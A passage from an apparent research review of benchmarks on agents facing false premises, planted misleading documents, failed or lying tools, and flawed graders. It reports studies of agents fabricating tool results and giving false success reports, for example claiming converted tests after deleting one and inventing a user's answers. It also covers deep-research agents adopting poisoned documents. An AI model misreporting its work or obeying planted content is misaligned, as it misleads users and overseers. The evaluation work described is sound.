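One explanation is that documents rarely deny false claims that nobody has made. A page about tigers describes their cubs without mentioning that tigers don't lay eggs. Across all the unanswerable questions, models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when the search results contained only signs that the question had no answer, and 16% to 20% of the time when the results contained only text that seemed to support an answer. These groups contain different questions, so the evidence may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers added ten documents per question saying that it could not be answered, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the new documents ranked poorly in searches.

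Changing the instructions worked better. Abstention rose by 10 to 13 points when six of the models were told they could abstain, shown examples, or made to judge first whether the question was answerable. Each method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. Several of the companies have since released newer models.

A search agent may also have to do some research before it can recognise a false premise. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) builds multi-step questions in which the early steps are valid and identify a person or thing, but the last step assumes something false about it. An agent can do the early steps correctly and still accept the false premise.

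### How the user states the claim

Models seem to accept a falsehood more readily when a question takes it for granted. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) presented falsehoods about the same 25 facts to Minerva-7B, a small model, in five ways. Questions that presupposed the falsehood misled the model on 18 facts, while each of the other wordings misled it on one to four. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a finding by Sahoo that agents made fewer unsupported tool calls when the user stated an assumption outright instead of presupposing it. Two of the three models also made fewer justified calls, so part of the effect may have been general caution.

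The user's confidence matters too. *SemVerBench* (2026) added tentative hints, such as "I think the answer is...", to 61 hard questions about software versions. Wrong hints typically changed no more than two of a model's answers, while right hints raised one Claude Sonnet model's accuracy from 67% to 97%. The models could check these answers by working through the rules, which probably helped them reject the wrong hints.

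A user's insistence can have a much larger effect. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models passages that contained the right answer, then a message in which the user was certain of a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. Accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron 3 Nano and 12.6 points for gpt-oss-120b, compared with when they got the same passages without the wrong answer. When the message stopped gpt-oss-120b from answering correctly, the model abstained more often than it agreed with the user.

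### False claims during tool tasks

*Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi et al., 2025) inserted false claims into 197 multi-turn tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which grades the final state of a simulated environment. In some runs, the user confidently or tentatively claimed that the wrong function would do the job. In others, a tool's output included a false policy note, such as an instruction to clear a temporary buffer.

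The researchers call it compliance when the agent uses the suggested function at least once in the same turn. Here "compliance" means following a false claim, so a high rate is bad. These are the averages for all 11 models, with five of them shown separately:

| Model | Task success with no false claim | Followed confident user | Followed tentative user | Followed tool note | Largest fall in task success |
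|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM 2 32B | 80.7% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 29.9% | 20.3 points |
| xLAM 2 3B | 70.6% | 28.4% | 21.3% | 23.4% | 14.2 points |
| Watt Tool 70B | 70.0% | 47.5% | 37.6% | 32.0% | 16.8 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.3% | 34.5% | 26.2% | 41.1% | 19.3 points |
| ToolACE 2 8B | 46.7% | 47.2% | 41.3% | 32.0% | 16.8 points |
| Average of 11 | 63.2% | 36.3% | 27.7% | 27.8% | 16.9 points |

Most models followed false claims from a confident user more often than those in a tool note, but Qwen3 32B did the opposite. Task success was a poor guide to how often a model followed false claims. For example, xLAM 2 8B followed a confident user's false claim in 33.5% of runs, but its success rate fell by an average of only 7.6 points from 77.2%.

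An agent can follow a false claim and still succeed if the extra call only reads data, or if the agent later undoes any change the call made. On average, a model followed the false tool note in 14.5% of the tasks it completed both with and without the note, and in 57.1% of those it completed only without it. Following the note was much more common in failed runs, but a success rate would still miss the unnecessary calls in successful runs.

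The rates depend on what counts as a mistake, and they include calls the agent might have made anyway. An agent may also have good reason to obey a policy note from a tool, since operators set policies that override a user's wishes. The 11 models are older and weaker than today's leading agents.

A false claim can also lead an agent to undo good work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests this with 365 tasks in which an agent is falsely told that correct work contains an error. The files the agent can inspect do not contain the facts needed to check the claim, so it should leave the work unchanged and ask for evidence.

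### False conclusions planted in documents

The documents an agent reads can contain false claims even when the request is sound. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. Their software, MisKnow-Agent, generates a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and documents that support it. The researchers added these documents to the agents' search results and counted how many reports endorsed the false conclusion, excluding those that only mentioned or refuted it.

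They ran two agent harnesses, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion at these rates:

| Planted documents | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One, in the style of a research paper | 54.7% |
| Three, in the style of research papers | 61.0% |
| Five, in the style of research papers | 58.3% |
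| Three, in the style of online posts | 37.5% |
| Three, in the style of research papers from less authoritative institutions | 46.2% |

A single false document caused most of the harm, and its position in the search results made little difference. Timing had a much larger effect, because an agent that sees a false document early has more chances to find better information. Agents adopted 40.5% of the false conclusions when the documents appeared before the research began, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report.

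The three models could recognise the documents as false when asked, since Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including these three, had judged misleading after searching for evidence. The same models then adopted the false conclusions while doing research. Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted them, in 27% of reports with one misleading document and 54% of reports with three.

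Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, whose adoption rates ranged from 60% to 76% depending on the model. A prompt telling the agent to verify its evidence lowered the range to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, the range was 15–62%, and Intern-S1-Pro did worse than with either one alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false documents again.

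*DRNOISE* (2026) measures how often a planted document replaces an answer that the agent can otherwise find. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier was certified on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records, such as certification logs and delivery schedules, both lead to Brindle Components. In the noisy version, the agent can also find a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication. The main measure is

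conditional deference = tasks answered correctly without the false document but with its answer when it is present / tasks answered correctly without it

| Model | Accuracy without false document | Accuracy with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

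A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, lost only 7.3 points, but it had answered just 13% of the tasks correctly to begin with.

Every GPT-5.4 run with the false document also retrieved at least one true record. But the agent searched less, an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers put all the records and the false document in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. It could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the evidence, but it often stopped searching too soon.

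The test makes the false answer easier to find than the true one, because only the false document states its answer outright. In one comparison, the researchers replaced a set of records with a document that stated the right answer, and GPT-5.4's deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. The figures are therefore most relevant to questions whose answers nobody has written down.

A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document from 12% to 28%. Two instructions that specifically told it to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised accuracy to 67% and 64%. The researchers wrote these two instructions with the trap in mind. Every planted summary in DRNoise is also false, so an agent could do well by distrusting all summaries. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have since released newer models.

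### Disputing true premises

Like the paired tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN*, a test of false premises needs matched controls, in this case similar requests whose premises are true. Evaluators can then report

correction rate = false premises disputed / requests with false premises

false-challenge rate = true premises disputed / requests with true premises

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows why an evaluation needs questions with sound premises as well as false ones. It gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 questions of each kind. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly disputed none of the false premises. With a prompt telling it to challenge them, it disputed 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones, for example by claiming that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so its challenges did not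 help distinguish between the two.

The researchers then trained a classifier to detect false premises and told Llama to challenge only the questions the classifier flagged. The correction rate was 42%, lower than with the challenge prompt alone, and the false-challenge rate was 14%. But the gap between the two rates grew from 17 to 28 percentage points.

If most real requests are sound, even a modest false-challenge rate can produce more wrong challenges than right ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests have a false premise. With the challenge prompt, Llama would rightly dispute 37 requests and wrongly dispute about 540. With the classifier, it would rightly dispute 21 and wrongly dispute 133, so about six out of seven challenges would still be mistaken.

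Some models rarely reject true premises. The on-device model that made up answers to 69.1% of false-premise questions wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 sound ones. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, the average rate of wrongful corrections was about 1% in the opening turns, where all the premises were true. Developers have room to make such models more sceptical, provided they keep measuring both how often the models accept false premises and how often they reject true ones.

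The controls also need checking. FalseQA, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench, has 687 questions labelled answerable and 687 labelled unanswerable. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found the question "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" in both groups, so a model that responded to it the same way both times would have been marked wrong once.

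## Answers and success reports that tool results do not support

An agent can also make a false claim of its own, without a misleading request or document. The most serious kind is the false success report, in which the agent says it did or found something when the trace shows it did not. A shop's agent might tell a customer that a $72 refund is on its way although the refund never went through. The evidence for such a claim can be missing for several reasons:

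| What went wrong | Refund example |
|---|---|
| The agent never called the tool | It announces a refund it never requested |
| The tool failed and reported an error | The refund call times out |
| The tool reported success but returned nothing usable | The status is "ok" but the amount is blank |
| The tool returned a plausible wrong value | It returns another customer's refund |
| The answer went beyond the tool's result | The agent adds an arrival date that no tool supplied |

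An unsupported answer may still be correct. If refunds usually take five working days, an agent that guesses five will often be right, and a grader that checks only the answer will pass it.

### Right answers without evidence

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) measured lucky guesses of this kind with small table puzzles. The model must say which of five candidates qualifies, but the table lacks a field that could change the answer. The instructions forbid guessing, and one tool call would supply the field. A program tries every possible value of the field to see whether the answer changes. If it does, a model that names a candidate without looking up the field has no basis for its choice.

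In one experiment, Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers to 21 of 64 puzzles, and 11 of those answers were right by luck. Its accuracy was therefore 84%, although only 67% of its answers were supported by evidence. When a program supplied the missing field after each unsupported answer, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 correct ones.

In a larger experiment, Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 runs. It withdrew all 33 when shown a value for the missing field that contradicted them, but none when given an extra turn with no new information. Gemma 4 31B looked up the field in all 512 of its runs. The puzzles are artificial, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents guess in ordinary work.

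### ToolFailBench

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, makes lucky guesses less likely by having tools return values that differ from what a model probably remembers. A model that relies on its memory of a company's share price, for example, will give a different figure from the tool's. The benchmark has 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 control tasks that the model should answer directly, all in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity or real estate. It has four failure labels:

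- **Tool-skip:** the model makes no valid call to a tool it needs.
- **Result-ignore:** the model calls the tool but does not use the result.
- **Output-fabrication:** the model calls the tool and adds invented details to the result.
- **Unnecessary tool use:** the model calls a tool on a control task.

A rule-based program and two language models vote on the label for each run. The clean-use rate is the share of the 750 tasks on which the model called the right tool and used its result. Soni tested 19 models, including these six (all figures are percentages):

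| Model | Clean use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Fabricated output | Unnecessary calls | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
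| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 | 8.9 |

Grok 4.3 had the highest clean-use rate, 86.33%. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same rate, but GPT-5.4 mini ignored results about eight times as often. On the control tasks, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 89 points lower than that of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B, mostly because Llama kept calling tools it did not need. Judged only on the other 750 tasks, Llama would have looked similar to Qwen2.5-7B.

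On the 750 tasks that needed a tool, 18 of the 19 models failed most often by skipping it. The harness may have caused some of these skips, because Soni capped replies at 1,024 tokens, the same limit that caused spurious tool-selection failures in ToolBottleneckBench. Each task involves a single request. xAI and OpenAI have also released newer models.

Soni left two further models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, out of the ranking because they made no valid tool calls on the tasks that needed one. Several of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. A grader that read only the answer could mistake this for careful sourcing. For Mistral 7B, the harness may have failed to recognise some of its calls.

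### Reporting a visible failure

When a tool fails openly, the agent only has to report the failure. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure-Transparent Agents* with 100 tasks that give the model a request and the record of a failed tool call. The failures include missing attachments, crashed programs and denied permissions. If a test program crashed, for example, the model should not say that the tests passed.

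Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and human annotators graded all 3,600 responses. The baseline instructions asked for an accurate and helpful reply. The plain version added that the model must not claim anything it had not observed or done. The structured version required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Instructions | False success | Fabricated detail | Useful response |
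|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Plain | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Structured | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The plain instruction worked much better for some models than for others. It cut false success reports from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the structured version, no model's rate exceeded 2%.

The baseline rate of false success depends heavily on the mix of requests. Among the first three models tested (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3), it reached 85% when the user forced a choice between options. False success was also common when the user pressed the model to hide the failure, but close to zero for neutral and urgent requests. Forced-choice and concealment requests make up two fifths of the tasks, probably a far larger share than in ordinary use.

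The study's main limitation is that it has no matched tasks in which the tool succeeds. A model that reported failure every time would have a false success rate of zero, so the results can't show whether the structured format also makes agents deny work they have completed. No second annotator graded the responses independently, and the four fields made the structured replies easy to recognise.

### Failures that look like successes

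Some tools return an "ok" status with a result that the agent cannot use. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, compared these unsignalled failures with ones that the tool reports as errors. In one example, a user asks for a bank balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" with an "ok" status. The researchers sort the possible replies into four types:

| Reply | Label |
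|---|---|
| The account service returned an unreadable value | Honest report |
| I am not able to access account balances | Unfaithful refusal |
| The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted | Hedged |
| The balance is $4,182.30 (or "is #Zx!!") | Fabrication |

The second reply is false because the tool exists to look up balances. Sethi and colleagues count unfaithful refusals and fabrications together as dishonest. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,024 items and based their main results on the 688 that asked for something the tool was designed to provide. In 14.1% of these, the response was dishonest:

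| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, with an error status | 0.0% |
| Redacted value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired value | 18.6% |
| Result without the requested field | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The 0.0% for signalled errors is consistent with the near-zero rates for neutral requests in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. Both results suggest that models usually report a failure honestly if the tool signals it and the user doesn't press for something else.

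The figure for redacted values may overstate the harm, because repeating an unusable value counts as fabrication. "Your balance is REDACTED" gets the same label as an invented balance, although the redacted reply would mislead few users.

Instructing the model in the prompt to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Instructing it to verify the result, without specifying how to report failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues audited included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

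Every tool result in this benchmark is unusable, so a model could score perfectly by always writing "FAILED". *Failure-Transparent Agents* has the same gap. Google has released newer models than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Why checking does not ensure a corrected answer

A tool can also run normally and return a plausible but wrong value. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up which store had the highest revenue. The data file lists Store B with $450,000, but the tool returns Store A with the same amount. The amount looks reasonable, so the agent can find the error only by checking the original rows.

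Tao and Yin altered tool results in this way but left the source data unchanged. The changes lowered a GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the harness. In a smaller comparison of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B, success fell in 17 of 18 combinations of model, harness and task type.

They then tested whether a second attempt would help Claude Haiku 4.5 when only the first relevant tool result was wrong. It succeeded on 89% of tasks with one attempt and on all of them when it started again from scratch and kept the second answer. When it was instead given its first answer and told to check it, it succeeded on 90%. That figure may understate how well checking works, because human graders passed every answer from the checking method on a sample of 20 tasks, while the automatic scorer had passed only 80%.

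Both methods benefited from correct data on later calls, but in another experiment later results could also be wrong. In 101 of its 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check had returned unaltered data, but an automatic search found the right answer in only one of those runs. So in most of the 101 runs, the agent had looked for better evidence and not found it.

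A controlled test on 24 other tasks, each run twice, supports this explanation. When the agent reviewed its work with correct new data, it got 47 of 48 answers right. With altered data it got none right, and starting again did no better. Counting checks is therefore a poor way to measure reliability. An evaluator also needs to record what each check returned and the agent's final answer.

Models can also abandon a correct answer when a tool returns a false one. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible false results from three tools. On questions that each model could answer correctly without a tool, the models adopted the false result in 56.4% of cases for web search, 33.5% for running code and 26.8% for summaries from another model. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without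 a tool, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given altered search results.

In their written reasoning, the models sometimes questioned the false result or even gave the right value, but their final answers rarely warned the user. MemToC found the same deference to wrong tools in smaller models. Instructing the models to verify results reduced this deference for all three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

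### What a web agent saw and what it claimed

Even when its tools work, an agent can claim more than it found. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. In one run, the user asked what the medical site WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but the agent had seen only a page of loosely related search results that did not say this.

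For each task, people listed the information that an agent must see to justify an answer, such as a product's price and dimensions. A language model then compared the agent's screenshots with the list and with the final answer. The benchmark has three scores:

task success = answers that appear to complete the task / all tasks

evidence success = apparent successes where the agent saw the required evidence / all tasks

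grounded success = evidence successes where the evidence supports the answer's main claims / all tasks

The differences between these scores divide apparent success into three parts. Combining the English and Korean results for the three commercial agents gives:

| Agent built on | Apparent success | Grounded | Evidence seen, but claims went further | Required evidence not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
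| Gemini | 83.2% | 48.6% | 21.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude | 75.9% | 31.8% | 15.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT | 60.9% | 35.0% | 14.5% | 11.4% |

The Claude agent was 15 points ahead of the GPT agent in apparent success but slightly behind it in grounded success. Its most common problem was not looking at the required evidence. The Gemini agent more often saw the evidence but made claims that went beyond it. The first problem calls for better searching and the second for more careful writing, but neither is visible in a task success rate.

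An ungrounded answer can still be true, because the agent may have remembered a correct fact or made a reasonable inference. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their strict rule may give such answers too little credit. The automatic judge's labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 126 runs. Three people also reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the judge had marked as missing required evidence, and all three agreed in 25 cases.

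### False success reports in failed runs

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false success reports in 9,876 published runs of *τ²*-Bench by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Unlike a non-compliant success, a run with a false success report does not reach its goal.

Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a false success report, or about 6% of all runs. The share of failed runs that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer also has tools and can check the result. Telecom is a single domain, so other differences between the domains could explain the gap.

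Advani assigned labels by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully". This could flag a true statement about one part of a failed task. A human review of 200 failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

Language models used as judges were poor at spotting these reports. Given one false success and one real success, the best judge tested ranked them correctly only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. When each flagged 10% of runs for review, a simple text classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it can help choose runs to review but can't replace a check of the database.

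A tool's success message can also be false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which the tool reports that each change to a patient's record succeeded, although it never changes any records. The grader accepts this message as evidence. An agent may therefore report success in good faith, and its score shows only that it sent the right request.

### Real coding sessions

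Most of these tests use tasks designed to expose errors, so their rates don't show how common false reports are in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 8,600 real coding sessions. The study comes from Transluce, an AI research organisation that also makes software for analysing agents' traces. The researchers looked for "overselling", or giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports.

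Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff, or about 1% overall. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending untested code into production. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not get to work.

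In another case, a user ran a planning session in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply all sixteen times without signalling an error. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file for other agents to follow and presented a summary of the decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

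In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the language model Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the cases that Claude had marked as severe. The rubric requires the judge to look for evidence behind each claim. If the agent says that the tests pass, for example, the judge must find the test run in the trace. This should make the judge less likely to accept a confident summary without evidence, but it could still miss cases.

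The second model reviewed only cases already marked as severe, so it could remove false alarms but not find missed cases. The true rate of severe overselling could therefore be higher. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

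## Grading rules that mix the measures

A grader can mix task success, instruction compliance and selective accuracy even when the evaluator plans to measure them separately. The grader has to classify every run, including runs whose answers it can't parse, and how it classifies those runs can change all three measures.

### A correct answer in the wrong format

Suppose a benchmark asks an agent 100 questions about delivery dates and tells it to end each reply with a line that starts "ANSWER:", followed by a date or "UNKNOWN". In 85 replies the agent includes the line, giving 60 right dates, 15 wrong dates and 10 UNKNOWNs. In the other 15 it states the right date in an ordinary sentence but leaves out the line. The evaluator could treat those 15 replies in four ways:

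| Treatment of the 15 replies | Task success | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Format compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60% | 90% | 67% | Not reported |
| Abstentions | 60% | 75% | 80% | Not reported |
| Right answers that broke a format rule | 75% | 90% | 83% | 85% |
| Excluded as invalid | 71% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

Counting the replies as wrong makes the agent look less reliable than it is. A selective accuracy of 67% suggests that one in three of its dates is wrong, when only one in six is. Counting the replies as abstentions makes the agent look more cautious than it is. An agent could also exploit this rule by leaving out the line whenever it was unsure. Excluding the replies hides the failure to comply, because every remaining reply complies.

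The third treatment keeps the date and the format separate. A company whose software reads the ANSWER line may still want to count the 15 replies as failures, since its software can't use them. It can then count only the right dates in the right format, which gives 60%. But readers who see only the figures in the first row can't work out that the agent found 75 of the dates.

### Counting abstentions in different ways

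Graders can count even a correctly formatted abstention in several ways. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine, using their benchmark *HALLMARK*. One tool, bibtex-updater, which they developed alongside the benchmark, sometimes gives no verdict. In their main results, they count these abstentions as "valid" verdicts, and on that basis the tool catches 82.0% of the faulty references.

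When grading language models, however, Kim and colleagues leave out abstentions. Under that rule, bibtex-updater catches 99.2% of the faulty references, with 86% coverage. Its output is the same under both rules, but it abstained on about 17% of the faulty references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6%, so the choice of rule determines which of the two scores higher. Kim and colleagues disclose both rules and publish the coverage, so a careful reader can spot the difference.

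*Good Memory Has ECC* (Berman and Deng, 2026) treats abstentions differently in two analyses. It asks models that handle images and text whether a short sequence appeared earlier in a long text or video. The analysis of how much a model remembers counts an abstention as incorrect, so a model that remembers half of the answers and abstains on the rest scores no better than one that guesses on every yes-or-no question. The other analysis separates abstentions from incorrect answers by reporting coverage and selective accuracy.

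### Prompts that change what the model does

Evaluators often require a fixed format so that a program can read the answer, but the requirement can also change the answer. In their study of stale answers, Walters and colleagues graded more than 30,000 replies, most of which had to end with a line such as "FINAL: ACCURATE". When they tested GPT-5.6 Luna without search, requiring this line lowered the model's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose.

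Most of the answer lines offered "CANNOT VERIFY" as an option, which may have prompted the model to abstain. Whatever the reason, the researchers conclude that their failure rates for Luna with live search are probably too low. Two benchmarks could test this model on the same false claims and get very different results because only one required an answer line.

A prompt can also improve a score by moving runs into a category that the score leaves out, such as abstentions. In *HALLMARK*, most language models flagged too many genuine papers published after their training ended. Reminding a model of its training cutoff reduced these false alarms, mostly because the model abstained more often. Someone who saw only the false-alarm rate would think that the model had become better at recognising genuine papers.

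Some other instructions have little effect on how often models answer. Berman and Deng told models that a right answer earned three points and a wrong one lost one, then changed the scoring to one point and minus four. The confidence a model needed to gain points on average by answering rose from 25% to 80%, but coverage hardly changed. Many of the models abstained more under the first, more lenient scoring. Evaluators therefore have to measure a prompt's effect, because they can't reliably predict it from the wording.

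### A perfect score for never calling a tool

Some graders search the output for expected words. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) describes two small Spanish-language cybersecurity models that scored 0.660 and 0.650 on such a test of tool use. The grader could give credit whenever the right tool's name appeared in the reply, so a model could pass by writing about a tool without calling it. Santillana then required a properly formed call on six examples from the models' own training data. The smaller model produced one on all six, and the larger model produced none.

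Another test had 166 prompts that needed a tool call and 72 that did not. Some of the 72 were general security questions. Others were near misses, which were conceptual questions about something a tool could look up, such as an IP address or a known software vulnerability.

| Model | Passed when a call was needed | Unnecessary calls, general questions | Unnecessary calls, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
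| Smaller model | 42.8% | 64.6% | 91.3% |
| Larger model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Larger model after more training | 53.6% | 33.3% | 78.3% |

The larger model made only one tool call across all 238 prompts. Its rate of unnecessary calls was 0%, a perfect score on the prompts where no call was wanted, but it passed none of the prompts that needed one. The near-miss prompts test for the opposite fault, calling a tool whenever a suitable term appears. Testing the retrained model on general questions alone would have understated this fault.

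Grading for prompts that need no tool call should also require an answer. When Santillana counted degenerate replies, such as empty ones, as failures, the larger model's score on these prompts fell from 100% to about 56%. Even that rule is lenient, because a reply could pass with a wrong answer. The control tasks in *ToolFailBench* are stricter, since the model must give the correct answer without calling a tool.

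Both of Santillana's models are tiny by current standards, and 18 of the 72 no-call prompts are duplicates, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. But the scoring flaw would favour any model that rarely calls tools.

### What each kind of grader misses

| Grader | What it checks | Common mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| State check | The final files, database or settings | Rejects a valid result that the designer did not foresee; misses rules broken along the way |
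| Text or trace rule | Exact words, values or tool calls | Rejects a correct paraphrase; accepts a mere mention |
| Language-model judge | The meaning of the answer or trace | Believes a confident false claim; gives different verdicts with a different model or prompt |
| Person | Whatever there is time to read | Misses details; gives inconsistent verdicts |

State checks are hard to pass with a confident message alone, but they can still give the wrong grade if their conditions are badly written. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own grader with the official state checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Its grader passed 28 runs that the official checks had failed. According to the paper, the official checks were wrong in about 18 of them.

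Grading programs can miss tool calls or accept wrong ones. Santillana found that one of the project's own grading programs deleted the special markers around a tool call before searching for them. It reported no calls in eight replies, but the corrected program found a call in all eight. Another program accepted any non-empty search term, even if the model had looked up the wrong item. Fixing this lowered the smaller model's pass rate on four of the tools from 72.6% to 47.4% and the retrained larger model's from 65.2% to 54.1%, which put the larger model ahead.

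A language-model judge can mark a correct paraphrase as correct, but the choice of judge affects the scores. Soni used one judge from the Qwen family and one from the GLM family. The Qwen judge's scores for correct tool use were about six points lower on average than the GLM judge's. They were lower for both Qwen models and other models, so there was no sign that the judge was biased towards its own family.

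People are the usual standard for checking other graders, but they aren't perfectly consistent. In the stale-evidence study, researchers graded 103 items a second time without seeing their first labels and gave 96 of them the same label.

### Limiting a judge's mistakes

One safeguard is to let a language model pass an answer but never fault it. Walters and colleagues did this when checking whether a cited page contradicted the answer. A program first settled what could be checked mechanically, such as whether a quotation appeared word for word on the page. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read the page without seeing the agent's reply, so its confident tone couldn't influence the judgment. The judge had to support each finding with a quotation, which a program checked against the page. Anything the judge could not pass went to a person.

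For each type of question, the researchers used the judge only after it had agreed with human labels at least 90% of the time. They graded a random 5% of items entirely by hand and rechecked a sample of the judge's passes. A person agreed with 181 of 194 passes in that sample.

With this design, the judge's mistakes can cause a fault to be missed, but can't add a false one to the count. This suits a study of rare faults. Only 1.0% of Luna's graded answers had a contradictory citation in the controlled tests, so a few wrongly reported faults would have changed the rate substantially. The drawbacks are that the true rate may be somewhat higher and that people had to grade 4,108 answers.

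Another safeguard is to combine different kinds of graders. *ToolFailBench* takes a majority vote among a rule-based program and two judges, and keeps the program's label if all three disagree. One judge follows a decision tree, and the other must list the relevant evidence before choosing a label. Together the judges overruled the program in 8.4% of cases, often because a model had used the tool's result correctly but written it differently from the expected text.

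The vote raised the average rate of correct tool use from 71.1% to 75.0%, but some models gained much more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 68.9% under the program alone to 76.5% with the vote, overtaking Qwen3.5-9B, which slipped from 70.4% to 70.0%. A text rule can therefore penalise a model's writing style as if it were a failure to use the tool. Voting still doesn't remove every error, because the two judges may share blind spots, as Soni acknowledges.

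To show how far graders agree, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges each flag 5 of 100 runs as faulty but only one of those runs is the same, they agree on 92 runs, mostly because both leave most runs unflagged, but their kappa is only 0.16. Soni's graders showed this pattern on unnecessary tool calls, with 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.23, calculated with a version for three graders. A report on a rare fault therefore needs to include both percent agreement and kappa.

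### A grader that can abstain

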